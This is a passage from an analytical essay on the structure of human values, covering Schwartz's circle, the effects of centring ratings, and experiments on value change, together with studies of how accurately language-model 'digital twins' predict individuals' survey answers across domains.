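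These explanations are plausible, but the researchers offered them after seeing the map. Dependability also had a reliability of only .55, so its position could be partly noise. But Wang and colleagues note that a 49-group study by Schwartz and Jan Cieciuch found the same displacement in its Chinese data, and that dependability correlated strongly with achievement in another Chinese study. I think the displacement is probably real, though it could reflect how Chinese readers understand the items as well as what they value. There is less evidence for the new position of security, which Wang and colleagues describe as distinctive to their study.

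The structure was nearly identical for men and women. It differed most among people aged 51 to 60. On a measure where 1 means a perfect match with the whole sample and anything below .85 counts as inconsistent, this group scored .78 on one axis and .48 on the other. Wang and colleagues suggest that growing up around the Cultural Revolution might have affected this generation's values. But the group had only about 90 people, so chance could easily account for much of the difference.

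### What a flat map leaves out

The usual summary of how well a map fits is a version of stress called Stress-1:

$$\text{Stress-1} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum (d_{ij} - \hat{d}_{ij})^2}{\sum d_{ij}^2}}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between items $i$ and $j$ on the map, and $\hat{d}_{ij}$ is the distance implied by the correlations after a transformation that preserves their order. A perfect map has a stress of 0.

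For the 48 items in the six-point samples, Schwartz and colleagues report a stress of .19 and "dispersion accounted for" of .96. The second figure is 1 − .19², the share of the squared distances that the map reproduces. It doesn't mean that two dimensions explain 96% of the differences between people, and it doesn't measure how strong the original correlations were.

Stress also depends on how many points are on the map. In *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, stress was .274 when the researchers mapped 56 separate items and .115 when they mapped the same people's scores on ten values. Averaging items into scores removes noise, and ten points are easier to arrange than 56. *Value-related educational goals of primary school teachers* reports a stress of .056 for ten values in Swiss and British survey data. We can't judge well from these figures how many dimensions values have without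 knowing how much a third dimension would improve the fit.

The map also doesn't show how reliably each value was measured. Nature and humility both appear as points, but in the six-point samples, Schwartz and colleagues' reliability figures imply that about 76% of the variation in scores for nature reflects the value itself, compared with only 40% for humility.

Most importantly for transfer, the map doesn't show how much of each value is specific to it. Humility and interpersonal conformity were so close in the six-point data that they shared a region. Yet the factor analysis, which separates the values from the noise in individual items, estimated their correlation at only .58. So even with perfect measurement, one would explain only about 34% of the variation in the other. In the eleven-point data, the correlation was .31, so one would explain about 10%.

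Most pairs of values share less than that. Across all 171 pairs in the six-point data, the correlations averaged .18 with a standard deviation of .23. The average squared correlation is therefore .18² + .23², or about .09, so a perfectly measured value would on average account for about 9% of the variation in another. Several values together would predict more, particularly if they included close neighbours.

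## How well values in one domain predict values in another

Schwartz's circle describes personal goals. Researchers have modeled moral judgments and political attitudes separately. If the same few dimensions described all three domains, a system could infer much of a person's morality and politics from their goals.

### Other maps of values

Psychologist Valdiney Gouveia's functional theory of values uses fewer categories for personal goals than Schwartz's theory does. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* (Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio, 2018) explains that the theory sorts values by whether they express a need to survive or a need to thrive, and by whether they guide people towards personal goals, social goals or "central" goals between the two. This gives six groups of three values each. For example, power, prestige and success are personal survival values, and affection, belonging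 and support are social thriving values. The theory rests on questionnaire data from adults and children. Schwartz has argued that it isn't distinct from his own theory.

In Moral Foundations Theory, Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists proposed that judgements of right and wrong draw on a few separate kinds of intuition, or foundations. Their original questionnaire measured five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In 2023 Mohammad Atari and colleagues revised it using data from 25 populations. They found that fairness covers two distinct concerns, equality (treating everyone the same) and proportionality (rewarding people for what they contribute), which makes six foundations. Researchers often group the original five into "individualizing" foundations (care and fairness), which protect individuals, and "binding" foundations (loyalty, authority and purity), which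 hold groups together.

People apply a moral foundation to everyone, unlike a personal goal. *The importance of moral fit to expectations of academic and professional wellbeing* gives the example of someone who values stimulation. That person may find someone who loves security a bit dull, but probably not immoral. But someone who cares strongly about purity is likely to condemn a person who breaks rules of chastity.

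Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray think all moral judgement rests on the perception of harm. On their account, an act seems wrong to the extent that someone appears to be deliberately hurting a vulnerable victim. A person who condemns flag burning, for instance, may see it as hurting the country or its soldiers. Part of the evidence comes from experiments in which people judged acts that the researchers had designed to be victimless. Participants often saw victims anyway, and more so when they had to answer quickly. Critics reply that people may first decide an act is wrong and then look for a victim.

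Even if Schein and Gray are right, moral differences between people could have many dimensions. Two people might both condemn only what they see as harmful, yet disagree about whether harm comes to embryos, animals, nations or souls. Knowing a person's view on harm to animals might not help predict their view on harm to nations.

The two Inglehart–Welzel axes describe the main ways in which countries' values differ, and people within one country may differ in other ways. Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found the axes by running a factor analysis on countries' average answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about religion, politics, family and work. One axis runs from traditional values, such as religious faith and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to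 self-expression values, such as tolerance and political participation. Hofstede argued that his own cultural dimensions exist only between countries, although Hanel and colleagues note that other researchers have since measured them in individuals.

Describing political attitudes may take more dimensions. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026) uses five, including social liberalism, to describe attitudes in 155 countries.

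The models of human values overlap most on the contrast of following tradition and authority versus going one's own way. This contrast appears in Schwartz's opposition between conservation and openness, in the binding foundations of moral foundations theory, and in the first Inglehart–Welzel axis. The models overlap less on the contrast between self-interest and concern for others. For example, Hanel and colleagues point out that Inglehart's older materialism scale leaves out both benevolence and power.

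### A direct comparison

Two value questionnaires with similar labels may measure different things. To check whether they do, Hanel and colleagues gave seven questionnaires to 271 psychology students at Cardiff University. They dropped Rokeach's survey for statistical reasons and others, including Inglehart's materialism scale, for low reliability. The three they could use measured Schwartz's 19 values, the functional theory's six groups of values, and "social value orientation", using a task where people divide points between themselves and a stranger.

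Some scales in the functional theory's questionnaire correlated strongly with scales in Schwartz's. Normative values (obedience, religiosity and tradition) correlated .71 with Schwartz's tradition, and promotion values (power, prestige and success) correlated .54 to .59 with his power and achievement. Other scales matched less closely. Existence values, for example, correlated .47 with personal security but also .38 with achievement. Only 6 of the 114 correlations between the two questionnaires were negative, probably in part because some students rated everything highly.

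When the researchers put both questionnaires on one map, two dimensions fitted poorly, with a stress of .25. A third dimension lowered the stress to .16, but it mostly separated one questionnaire from the other, so the researchers think it reflects the question formats. Anyone counting dimensions across domains could mistake a difference in format for a dimension of values, because different domains usually come with different questionnaires.

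Hanel and colleagues then tested how well each instrument predicted three things the students reported about themselves. The analysis included 236 students, 212 of them women. The figures are shares of variance, adjusted for the number of predictors:

| Outcome | Schwartz's 19 values | Functional theory | Dividing points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping others | 14% | 6% | under 1% |
| Mental health | 16% | 3% | under 1% |
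| Environmental behaviour | 23% | 8% | 2% |

Adding the functional theory's smaller set of values to Schwartz's raised each figure by only about one percentage point. The best single predictor was valuing nature, which correlated .48 with environmental behaviour. That correlation alone accounts for 23% of the variance, as much as all 19 values together after the adjustment. Almost all of the prediction therefore came from the value whose content was closest to the behaviour.

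### From goals to morality and politics

Zapko-Willmes, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *Basic value orientations and moral foundations*, expected that people who hold conservation values would tend to endorse the binding moral foundations, and that people who hold self-transcendence values would tend to endorse the individualizing ones. They also thought values and foundations might share genetic influences. Data on more than 32,000 people from five cross-cultural samples broadly fit the expected associations between values and foundations, but each also predicts some moral variables that the other doesn't, which supports treating them as distinct.

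Links with politics show a similar pattern. Van Leeuwen found that conservatism was consistently associated with moral values of deference in samples from the United States, Denmark, the Netherlands and an international online pool.

*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) provides the best evidence on the size of these links. The study used data from 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, to predict 15 attitudes on subjects such as immigration, trust, religion, climate change and obedience. The predictors were the 21 Schwartz value portraits, the person's country and nine background facts such as age, education and health. Together these accounted for 19% of the variance on average, and between 9% and 27% for individual attitudes. Suchecki and Florès estimated each predictor's share by adding the predictors in many different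 orders and averaging what each contributed. Values accounted for about 7 of the 19 percentage points, and country and background for about 6 each.

A contribution of 7 points corresponds to a correlation of about .27. Single survey questions are noisy, so the true links are stronger. Even so, .27 is much weaker than the correlation of .54 that Schwartz found between conformity and a belief in discipline, which are nearly the same thing. Values again best predicted attitudes with similar content. The portrait about caring for nature accounted for a quarter of what could be predicted about feeling responsible for climate change. The portrait about equal treatment accounted for only 14% of what could be predicted about support for reducing income differences, while country accounted for 36%.

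### Predicting one person's answers

A system that serves one user can combine many weak clues about that person's values. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, tested how well language models do this. They turned 253 World Values Survey questions into plain statements, such as "I believe in hell", and recorded which ones each of 93,279 people had chosen. A model read up to 200 of one person's statements and predicted that person's answers to 39 other questions, three from each of 13 categories. The researchers ran this test on 800 people, using three different sets of 39 questions.

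In the simpler version, which mostly offered two options such as agree and disagree, OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 54.8% of the time with no information about the person. Fifty of the person's answers raised this to 60.6%, and 200 raised it to 63.5%, so the first 50 helped about twice as much as the next 150. Demographic facts alone gave 60.3%. But always choosing the most common answer worldwide gave 65.0%, which beat every model that Jiang and colleagues tested without extra training.

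The models were at a disadvantage because they weren't given the most common answers. Methods that could learn from other respondents did better. The majority vote of the 24 people whose answers most resembled the person's was right 73.7% of the time. A small language model trained on other people's answers reached 74.7%, or about 29 of the 39 questions. Always choosing the most common answer got 25 right, and the trained model made 28% fewer mistakes. Part of the gain may come just from inferring which country the person lives in.

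These 200 answers covered the same categories as the questions, so the test mixes transfer between domains with transfer inside them. Jiang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o answers from only one category at a time, which makes it possible to separate the two. The last column below averages their results over the 12 other categories:

| Category predicted | No answers | Answers from the same category | Answers from one other category (average) |
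|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 37.2% | 75.9% | 42.3% |
| Ethics | 65.5% | 78.9% | 65.7% |
| Trust and membership | 53.9% | 73.4% | 54.9% |
| Migration | 32.4% | 49.1% | 35.8% |
| Security | 71.8% | 79.3% | 60.3% |
| All 13 categories | 54.8% | 62.9% | 53.6% |

Answers from the same category raised accuracy by 8 percentage points on average, while answers from another category lowered it slightly. A few pairs of domains were closely connected. Ethical views raised accuracy on religion from 37% to 64%, whereas answers about happiness left it almost unchanged at 36%. For security, transfer was clearly negative on average.

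A good predictor would ignore irrelevant answers, so the losses are GPT-4o's mistakes and don't show that most domains are unrelated. Some categories also supplied only three answers, while others supplied more than 40. A model trained on other people's responses would probably find connections that GPT-4o missed, but Jiang and colleagues didn't report this test for their trained model.

### Digital twins and unfamiliar questions

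Later studies have used more recent models. Many of these studies build "digital twins", which are language models given a large amount of information about one person and then asked to answer new questions as that person would.

*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test similar to Jiang's but entirely about politics. Language models used a person's answers to 28 questions from a Taiwanese election survey to predict their answers to 14 others. The best language model was right 52.1% of the time, compared with 46.6% for always choosing the most common answer. A random forest, a standard statistical method, reached 58.3% after learning from about 960 other respondents, so the person's answers contained information that the language models failed to use. The gap was widest on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification, where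 the language models averaged 23% and the random forest 56%. Every predicted question had a related question among the inputs. For example, the models were given how much a voter liked two parties before predicting the voter's opinion of a third. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well a model can predict values in a domain where it has none of the person's answers.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, came closer to testing that. They built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, mostly about personality, reasoning and economic choices. They then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects including privacy, luxury goods, politics and hiring by algorithm. Accuracy here means closeness on the answer scale, where 1 is perfect and random answers score .629:

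| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | .748 | .197 |
| 14 demographic facts | .746 | .145 |
| Nothing about the person | .734 | .080 |

A correlation of .197 accounts for about 4% of the variance, so the 500 answers helped the model tell people apart, but only a little. They helped much more on some questions. For example, on a question about feeling a lack of control, the full set of answers raised the correlation from .105 to .555. Switching to other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, didn't improve the overall results.

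Twins do much better on new questions from the survey they learned from. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 members of a long-running German panel and reached correlations as high as .590 on 183 questions the twins hadn't seen. This result is probably better than Peng's partly because the unseen questions were more similar to the seen ones, although the models and people also differed.

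Kinzinger and Hartmann also describe an earlier study that built twins from two-hour interviews and compared their accuracy with how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. The twins scored .83 on a general social survey and .80 on personality, but .66 on economic games. We would expect this gap if interviews reveal more about attitudes than about behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Peng and colleagues caution that the transcripts aren't public, so outsiders can't check how much the interviews overlapped with the questions.

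Direct tests that leave out a whole domain are still small. *HugAgent* (2025), a benchmark for simulating how individuals reason, tested GPT-4o's predictions for four people, one of whom expressed the same principles when discussing healthcare, surveillance and zoning. In all five runs for each person, accuracy was highest when the model was given information from the same domain, lower with information from another domain, and lowest with none. This is evidence of some transfer, but four people are too few to show how large it usually is. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) reports transfer to 30 new people and 20 new products, but only within one pricing task.

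### Why averages are easier to predict

Language models often look more impressive when researchers compare averages. The arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose that a share $V_c$ of the variance in an attitude lies between countries and a share $V_p$ lies between people in the same country. If a survey asks $n$ people in each country, the share of the variation in the country averages that reflects real differences between countries is

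$$\frac{V_c}{V_c + V_p/n}$$

If $V_c$ is 6%, roughly the share that country contributed in the European data, the formula gives 97% with 500 people per country, because individual differences cancel out in the average. But predictions based only on each country's exact average would correlate just .24 with individual answers, because they would be the same for everyone in a country.

*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) found a similar gap in practice. Two small language models received 20 background facts about each respondent in 30 countries and answered 42 survey questions as that person. For the better model, the typical correlation with country averages was .44. Within countries, the typical correlation with individuals was never above .028, although a simple regression on five demographic facts reached .21 in the human data.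 Almost all the useful information came from the country's name. Adding it to a person's age and sex raised the correlation with country averages from −.03 to .52. Averaging the neighbouring countries' survey results, without a language model, did slightly better, at .55.

The format of the answer scale caused part of the failure to predict individuals' answers. When Wang labelled the ends of the scale in words for 22 of the questions, the within-country correlation rose from .010 to .079, still well below the regression's.

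The models in the study by Suchecki and Florès also had each person's 21 value ratings. Their answers correlated .59 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and .55 (GPT-5-mini) with the estimated average answer for people with the same profile, but only .28 and .26 with the actual person's answer. People with the same profile disagree so much that even the estimated average correlates only .44 with individual answers. A more capable model could come closer to .44, but it would probably need more information about the person to go far beyond that.

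Language models can usually predict which attitudes go together. In *What Societies Are Polarized About*, a model answered survey questions as 75 invented people with different political outlooks. On questions strongly tied to one of the five political dimensions, the direction of its answers matched the human data 91% to 100% of the time.

Models overstate the strength of these connections. Suchecki and Florès found that the profile accounted for about 70% of the variance in the models' answers, compared with 19% in people's. The models relied especially on values that resembled the question. A person's rating of equal treatment accounted for 67% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers on reducing income differences, compared with 14% in real people's answers.

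The models' attitudes also varied along fewer dimensions than people's. Suchecki and Florès used a measure that equals 1 if a single component accounts for all 15 attitudes and 15 if the attitudes are uncorrelated. People scored 9.7 and the models just over 5. Noise and unshared variance raise the score, so the human figure doesn't mean that political attitudes have ten shared dimensions. The invented circle of ten values, for example, would score 6.1 despite having only two. But the comparison suggests that models link values much more tightly than people do, so a system that relied on those links would infer too much about a user's politics from a few stated values.

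## Compatible and opposed values within a person

When psychologists call two values opposed, they may mean that people who care a lot about one tend to care less about the other, that the two conflict when a person has to choose between them, or that coming to care more about one makes a person care less about the other. Schwartz's theory explains the correlations across people by the conflicts they face in everyday choices. But none of these three claims implies the next, and the surveys discussed so far mostly test only the first.

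Suppose someone has £100 to give away and must choose between a friend who can't pay the rent and a famine appeal. Helping the friend serves benevolence, and giving to the appeal serves universalism. These values are adjacent on Schwartz's circle, and people who care about one tend to care about the other, but the gift can serve only one of them. Giving the money to the friend doesn't have to make the giver care any less about famine.

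Values on opposite sides of the circle can also be compatible within a person. Coelho, Hanel and colleagues (2018), in *Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations*, give the example of family doctors. Achievement and benevolence are on opposite sides, but a doctor presumably needs both, because succeeding at the job largely consists of helping people. In a sample of doctors, the two values might be neighbours.

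### What centring does to the correlations

Most values correlate positively until researchers centre the ratings. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, calculated the correlations among the ten values in six samples, which gives 45 pairs of values in each:

| Sample | Positive pairs | Lowest correlation | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
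| 327 British psychology students | 100% | .05 | .39 | .66 |
| 69 British students | 89% | −.16 | .24 | .60 |
| 2,261 British residents | 96% | −.03 | .24 | .53 |
| 151 American adults | 76% | −.24 | .20 | .71 |
| 75 Iranian students | 89% | −.33 | .16 | .50 |
| 54,673 adults in 29 European countries | 98% | −.04 | .27 | .57 |

In the European data, even the most opposed pair is almost uncorrelated. The main reason is that people differ in how highly they rate everything, as Ana and Ben did in the earlier example. Each person's average rating correlated at least .978 with the first principal component, which accounted for 27% to 46% of the variance. So the largest dimension in raw ratings is how highly people rate values in general, and centring removes almost all of it.

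Centring also creates negative correlations. Suppose there are $k$ values, each with variance $v$ after centring, and let $c$ be the average covariance between two of them (the covariance is the correlation before dividing by the spread of the scores). Everyone's centred ratings add up to zero, so their sum doesn't vary at all. The variance of a sum is the total of all the variances plus the covariance of every pair, counted in both orders. Therefore

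$$kv + k(k-1)c = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{c}{v} = -\frac{1}{k-1}$$

With ten values, the average correlation is −1/9, or about −.11. The same formula gives the −.06 mentioned earlier for Rokeach's lists of 18. If the original ratings of the ten values were unrelated and equally variable, every pair would correlate at exactly −1/9. Even if the values are related, the average must be −1/9 as long as their centred variances are equal. We can therefore learn about people's values only from how the correlations differ between pairs.

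We can estimate what happens to a particular pair. If the raw ratings are equally variable and each value has about the same average correlation with the rest, centring turns a correlation of $r$ into

$$\frac{r - m}{1 - m}$$

where $m$ is the average of the whole table of raw correlations, including each value's correlation of 1 with itself. In the European data, $m$ is about .34. The lowest correlation therefore falls from −.04 to about −.58, and the highest falls from .57 to about .35. The order of the correlations stays the same, which helps explain why Borg and Bardi found the circle in maps of both raw and centred ratings. The centred ratings fitted a perfect circle better in every sample. In the European data, forcing the values onto one produced a stress of .045 with centred ratings and .101 with raw ones.

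How strong the opposition looks depends on whether we use centred or raw ratings. Centring alone would give unrelated values a correlation of −.11. The correlation of −.58 is much stronger than that, as is the −.43 that Schwartz found between power and universalism in Israeli students. But in most of these samples, people who give one value a higher raw rating hardly rate the opposite value any lower. The choice of ratings can even reverse a prediction. Learning that someone rates power highly would slightly raise our guess for most other values in raw ratings, but would lower our guess for universalism in centred ratings.

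Comparisons with other questionnaires suggest that some opposition is real but centring makes it look stronger. Borg and Bardi cite a meta-analysis of 60 studies relating values to personality. Valuing power correlated −.57 with agreeableness (a trait that includes kindness and cooperativeness) in studies with centred ratings, and −.25 in studies with uncentred ratings. Different people took part in the two sets of studies, so centring may not explain the whole difference.

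### Should researchers centre?

Schwartz argues for centring partly because trade-offs matter and partly because a high average may show only that someone agrees readily. Personality research gives the second reason some support. Borg and Bardi describe a study of people with little formal schooling whose tendency to agree with everything hid the expected five personality traits until researchers corrected for each person's average.

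Borg and Bardi reply that a high average rating may reflect how much a person is guided by values in general, which they call "value-guidedness". In the European sample, the average rating correlated .24 with feeling positive about oneself, .22 with having a sense of direction in life and .21 with optimism. No centred value correlated more than .11 with having a sense of direction. The average correlated less with attending religious services (.07) and meeting friends (.09), as Borg and Bardi had expected for more specific behaviour.

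These results don't rule out Schwartz's explanation. A person who readily says that portraits are "very much like me" may also readily agree with "I am always optimistic about my future". This habit would have less effect on answers about how often someone attends services. The results would therefore look much the same if the average reflected the habit.

A person's average rating across values, even if measured perfectly, would matter for some choices and not others. Suppose Carla rates power 6 and universalism 4, while Dev rates them 4 and 2. If we centre on these two values alone, both people get +1 and −1. Both would probably choose a highly paid job over an equally fulfilling job at a charity, but Carla would be more likely than Dev to get out of bed for a charity shift on Saturday. If a person judges an option by adding up how well it serves each value, weighted by the value's importance,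 then raising all the weights equally favours the option that serves more value in total, and makes no difference only when the totals are equal. Centring therefore suits choices that only trade one value against another, but it discards information about whether someone will make an effort for any value at all.

*Caveats of Non-Ipsatization of Basic Values*, a review and simulation study by Rudnev (2021), concludes that both centring and not centring can bias results. ("Ipsatization" covers centring and similar corrections.) Researchers have interpreted the shared part of the ratings as a response habit, a wish to look good or a general level of motivation, but according to the review, no single explanation has been established. In the simulation, centring tended to increase bias when the values were positively related to each other or to the shared part. That makes sense because centring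 then subtracts some of what the researcher wants to measure.

Centred ratings seem better for predicting which of two values a person will put first. But leaving out the average without saying so when counting the dimensions in people's ratings would make values look simpler than the full ratings are.

### Opposed values in one person's priorities

Values can form a circle in correlations across people even if individuals' own priorities don't fit that circle. To test whether they do, Borg and Bardi, working with Schwartz, had already analysed centred ratings from the first five samples in the table using unfolding, a method that puts people and values on the same map. A computer moves the points until each person is close to the values they rate highly and far from those they rate low. The method doesn't require the values to form a circle.

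In all five samples, the values formed a circle in roughly the order Schwartz predicted, and the map represented most individuals well. Coelho and colleagues mention another analysis that found this circular structure within people in 17 European countries. This is better evidence about individuals than correlations are, because a good fit requires each person's priorities to follow the circle. For example, someone close to power on the map should also be fairly close to achievement and far from universalism.

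When Borg and Bardi repeated the analysis with raw ratings, the map needed a third dimension. In the sample of 69 students, a flat map of the raw ratings no longer showed the circle. With three dimensions, the values in every sample lay almost entirely in a plane, and people with lower average ratings were further from that plane. Two people with the same priorities could therefore be at different distances from all ten values.

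These maps show that people seldom put opposed values at the top of their lists, but they don't rule out caring about both. Borg, Hermann and colleagues (2019), comparing two value questionnaires and the theories behind them, call someone who rates opposed values highly a "value generalist". That person's centred ratings would all be close to zero, which is consistent with the circle.

Such people may be common. The German sociologist Helmut Klages measured duty and security on one dimension and self-actualization and social engagement on another. He used the term "active realists" for people who scored high on both dimensions, and thought they coped especially well with varied demands. According to Borg and colleagues, active realists are often the largest group in studies using this classification. A critic objected that competent citizens should be able to set priorities among contradictory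 values. The disagreement is partly about measurement, since Klages used uncentred scores, which aren't adjusted for a person's average rating across all values. Borg and colleagues compared his method with Schwartz's in a survey of 3,272 people in Mannheim. Schwartz's method gave stable results with either questionnaire, while Klages's gave unstable results with the questionnaire from its own tradition.

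The circle may also come partly from what the value words mean. In seven studies with 1,086 people in Britain and Brazil, Coelho and colleagues asked participants how similar values were in meaning, rather than how important they were. In one study, 109 students made 120 comparisons among 16 values on a scale from 0 to 100. In others, people sorted values into piles or arranged them in space. The resulting maps broadly matched Schwartz's circle, both across people and within individuals.

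This makes it harder to infer conflict from distance on a map. Wealth and helpfulness mean different things, so they would be far apart on a map of meanings even if nobody had to choose between them. But meaning is unlikely to fully explain the circular pattern in importance ratings. Coelho and colleagues report that in earlier research, values more similar in meaning differed less in importance, but the correlation was only −.26.

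Pakizeh, Gebauer and Maio (2007), in *Basic human values*, had people rate values in pairs to test whether the circular structure of values is present in memory. The circle predicted patterns in how quickly people answered. This suggests that thinking about one value affects how people judge the next, although judging values is quite different from giving up one to get another.

### When people hold opposed values

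If opposed values conflict in everyday choices, we might expect people who strongly hold both to have a harder time. Arens, Christoffel and Stangier (2022), in *Value priorities and value conflicts in patients with mental disorders*, compared 209 patients at a German clinic with 209 people from the general population, matched on age and sex. They treated a person as holding a value if their centred score for it was above the 75th percentile. They classed anyone who held power or achievement as well as benevolence or universalism as having an "incompatible" pattern.

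Patients had this pattern more often. The difference was clear for self-enhancement and self-transcendence (p = .001). For openness and conservation, Arens and colleagues report a p-value of .049, but their test statistic corresponds to about .055, so this difference is borderline.

The clearer result could arise even if holding opposed values caused no distress. Patients gave power and achievement more weight than the comparison group did, and gave benevolence and universalism about the same weight, so more of them would pass the cut-off for both sides. The illness could also have changed their priorities. The patients also answered on a computer, while the comparison group answered in face-to-face interviews, where people may be less willing to admit to wanting power.

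A more direct test would make people choose between values. Bilsky, Gollan and colleagues point out in *On the relative importance of personal values* that the usual questionnaires never do this. They collect separate ratings, and the researcher works out the priorities by centring. One alternative is a social dilemma game, in which each player gains by keeping money but the group gains if everyone contributes. Bardi, Lee and colleagues, in *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change* (2009), cite work by Schwartz in which contributions depended on how important benevolence was compared with power, as well as on benevolence itself. We would expect this if the two values conflict in a choice. But the game is designed so that helping others requires a sacrifice, and the family doctor can often help patients without one.

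### Raising one value and measuring the rest

The claim about people that most resembles transfer in a language model is that strengthening one value changes others. Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues tested this claim in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* (2009) with 175 students at Cardiff University. They excluded nine of them who suspected something about the study's purpose.

The students first ranked 16 values, four from each of Schwartz's higher-order groups. The experimenters then showed most of them an invented ranking, supposedly the average for Cardiff students, with one group of values in the top four places. These students compared the ranking with their own, read a description of people who hold those four values and explained in writing why students might favour the values. A control group did a memory task instead. Finally, everyone ranked 16 new values, again four from each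 group, so students couldn't just copy the invented ranking.

The table shows the average change in places, with positive numbers for values that became more important:

| Values promoted | Self-transcendence | Self-enhancement | Openness | Conservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | +2.34 | −2.60 | −0.13 | +0.38 |
| Self-enhancement | −2.49 | +2.33 | +0.12 | −0.31 |
| Openness | −0.30 | −0.49 | +2.40 | −1.76 |
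| Conservation | +0.21 | −0.59 | −2.17 | +2.74 |
| None (control) | −0.06 | −0.25 | +0.18 | +0.05 |

As the circle predicts, the promoted group of values rose, the opposed group fell by nearly as much, and the other two groups didn't change significantly more than in the control condition.

Ranking forces some values down when others rise, but that doesn't explain why the opposed group accounted for almost all of the drop. If the drop were shared equally, a rise of 2.4 places for one group would lower each of the other three by 0.8 places. Students couldn't have learned this pattern from the invented rankings either, because those placed opposed and unrelated values at about the same level.

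The experiment still doesn't show that students cared less about the opposed values in absolute terms. Perhaps they came to care more about equality but wanted wealth as much as before, and ranked wealth lower because it was the value they were most willing to put below equality. Having students rate each value could have distinguished between these possibilities.

The size of the effect is another reason for caution. The gains were roughly two standard deviations, based on the spread among students in the same condition, and a brief exercise seems unlikely to have changed lasting values that much. Students may instead have been reporting what a good Cardiff student is supposed to value. The description also covered more than the four promoted values. For example, students in the self-transcendence condition read about tolerating and protecting people with different ways of life, and then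 ranked "broad-minded" and "social justice". The fall in opposed values is more informative than the rise in similar ones, because the self-transcendence description quoted in the paper doesn't mention wealth or authority.

Maio and colleagues measured the change shortly after the exercise, so they don't know how long the effects on other values last. Earlier studies using Rokeach's version of this method found changes in the promoted values that lasted more than six months.

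### Bringing a value to mind

The other four experiments used priming and didn't try to change anyone's values. Priming means bringing an idea to mind, usually without saying why, and then watching for effects on behaviour. In the first, 116 students unscrambled sentences containing words related to tradition, words related to stimulation or the names of furniture, and then compared themselves with the average student. Tradition words made students less inclined to deny having negative traits, and stimulation words made them more inclined to. Neither affected how highly they rated themselves on positive traits.

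The remaining experiments measured behaviour more directly. In one, 58 students worked with a leaky pen and sticky crayons while the experimenter noted how soon they cleaned up. In another, 60 students took a quiz and said which answers they wanted to know more about. In the last, 107 students searched for hidden words and were then asked to volunteer for unpaid research.

| Behaviour | After words for the matching value | After neutral words | After words for the opposed value |
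|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning up early (scored 1 to 4) | 3.21 (security) | 2.84 | 2.30 (self-direction) |
| Curiosity (ratio of answers requested to answers not known) | .46 (self-direction) | .36 | .24 (security) |
| Words found (standardised) | .71 (achievement) | −.17 | −.54 (benevolence) |
| Time volunteered (standardised) | .85 (benevolence) | −.13 | −.73 (achievement) |

The results in every row are in the predicted order. But in the cleaning and curiosity experiments, which had about 20 students per condition, only the difference between the two opposed values was significant, and neither kind of value word had a significantly different effect from neutral words. The last experiment gave stronger results, although the effect of benevolence words on the word search was again not quite significant.

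A bigger problem is that none of these experiments primed an unrelated value. Words about self-direction may have made students messier because self-direction opposes security, but words about achievement might have done the same. Without that comparison, the experiments show that opposed values have different effects on behaviour, but not that a value's position on the circle determines which behaviours it reduces.

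Psychologists have also grown much more doubtful of priming since 2009, because several well-known experiments failed to replicate. Findings that don't hold up often have small samples and p-values close to the significance threshold, so I would give these four experiments much less weight than the ranking experiment. Even if the effects are real, a student who volunteers less time after reading about success may care about helping people just as much as before.

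### How values change over months and years

Several things change at once outside the laboratory, so values might change in a less orderly way there. Bardi and colleagues expected the circle to appear anyway. Their example is an employee whose boss asks for something objectionable. If the employee has recently come to care more about both conformity and self-direction, every such request will be uncomfortable, and after enough of them one of the two values should weaken.

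To test this, they measured the values of four groups of people twice and subtracted each person's first scores from the second. They then analysed these changes the way others had analysed the values themselves. If the changes follow the circle, people who become more interested in power should also tend to become more interested in achievement and less interested in universalism.

| Sample | Time between surveys | Variance in changes explained by two components | Stress with predicted regions | Stress without them |
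|---|---|---|---|---|
| 811 school students, mostly in Germany | 9 months | 36% | .074 | .068 |
| 129 British university students | 1 year | 36% | .19 | .17 |
| 119 British university students | 3 months | 33% | .23 | .15 |
| 135 Australian adults | 2 years | 33% | .12 | .09 |

The last two columns compare a map that must keep the four higher-order values in separate regions with one that can place values anywhere. In three samples, requiring separate regions made the fit only slightly worse. The exception was the sample with three months between surveys. This could mean values take time to settle into a consistent pattern, as the story about the employee suggests, but one small sample is weak evidence.

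The order of the changes around the circle was also close to the order in the theory, with two deviations in each sample. Benevolence and universalism swapped places in three samples, as they had in many maps of the values themselves. Some deviations were larger. Among students surveyed three months apart, changes in stimulation and hedonism correlated −.26, although they should go together. Among the Australians, caring more about social justice and peace went with caring slightly more about security (.17), although the theory places these values apart.

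The shares of variance are weaker evidence than the order. Even if ten values changed independently, two components of centred scores would account for 22% of the variance in a very large sample. In a sample of about 120 people, chance correlations would raise this to roughly 30%. The British students' 33% and 36% are therefore not far above what we'd expect from unrelated changes. The 36% among the 811 school students is much better evidence, because chance adds little in a sample that large. Most of the change in any one value still seems to have been specific to that value or due to noise.

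Noise is a particular problem for change scores, because it enters twice while the stable part of the value cancels out. If a scale is equally reliable and equally variable in both surveys, the share of the variance in the changes that reflects real change is

$$\frac{\text{reliability} - \text{correlation between surveys}}{1 - \text{correlation between surveys}}$$

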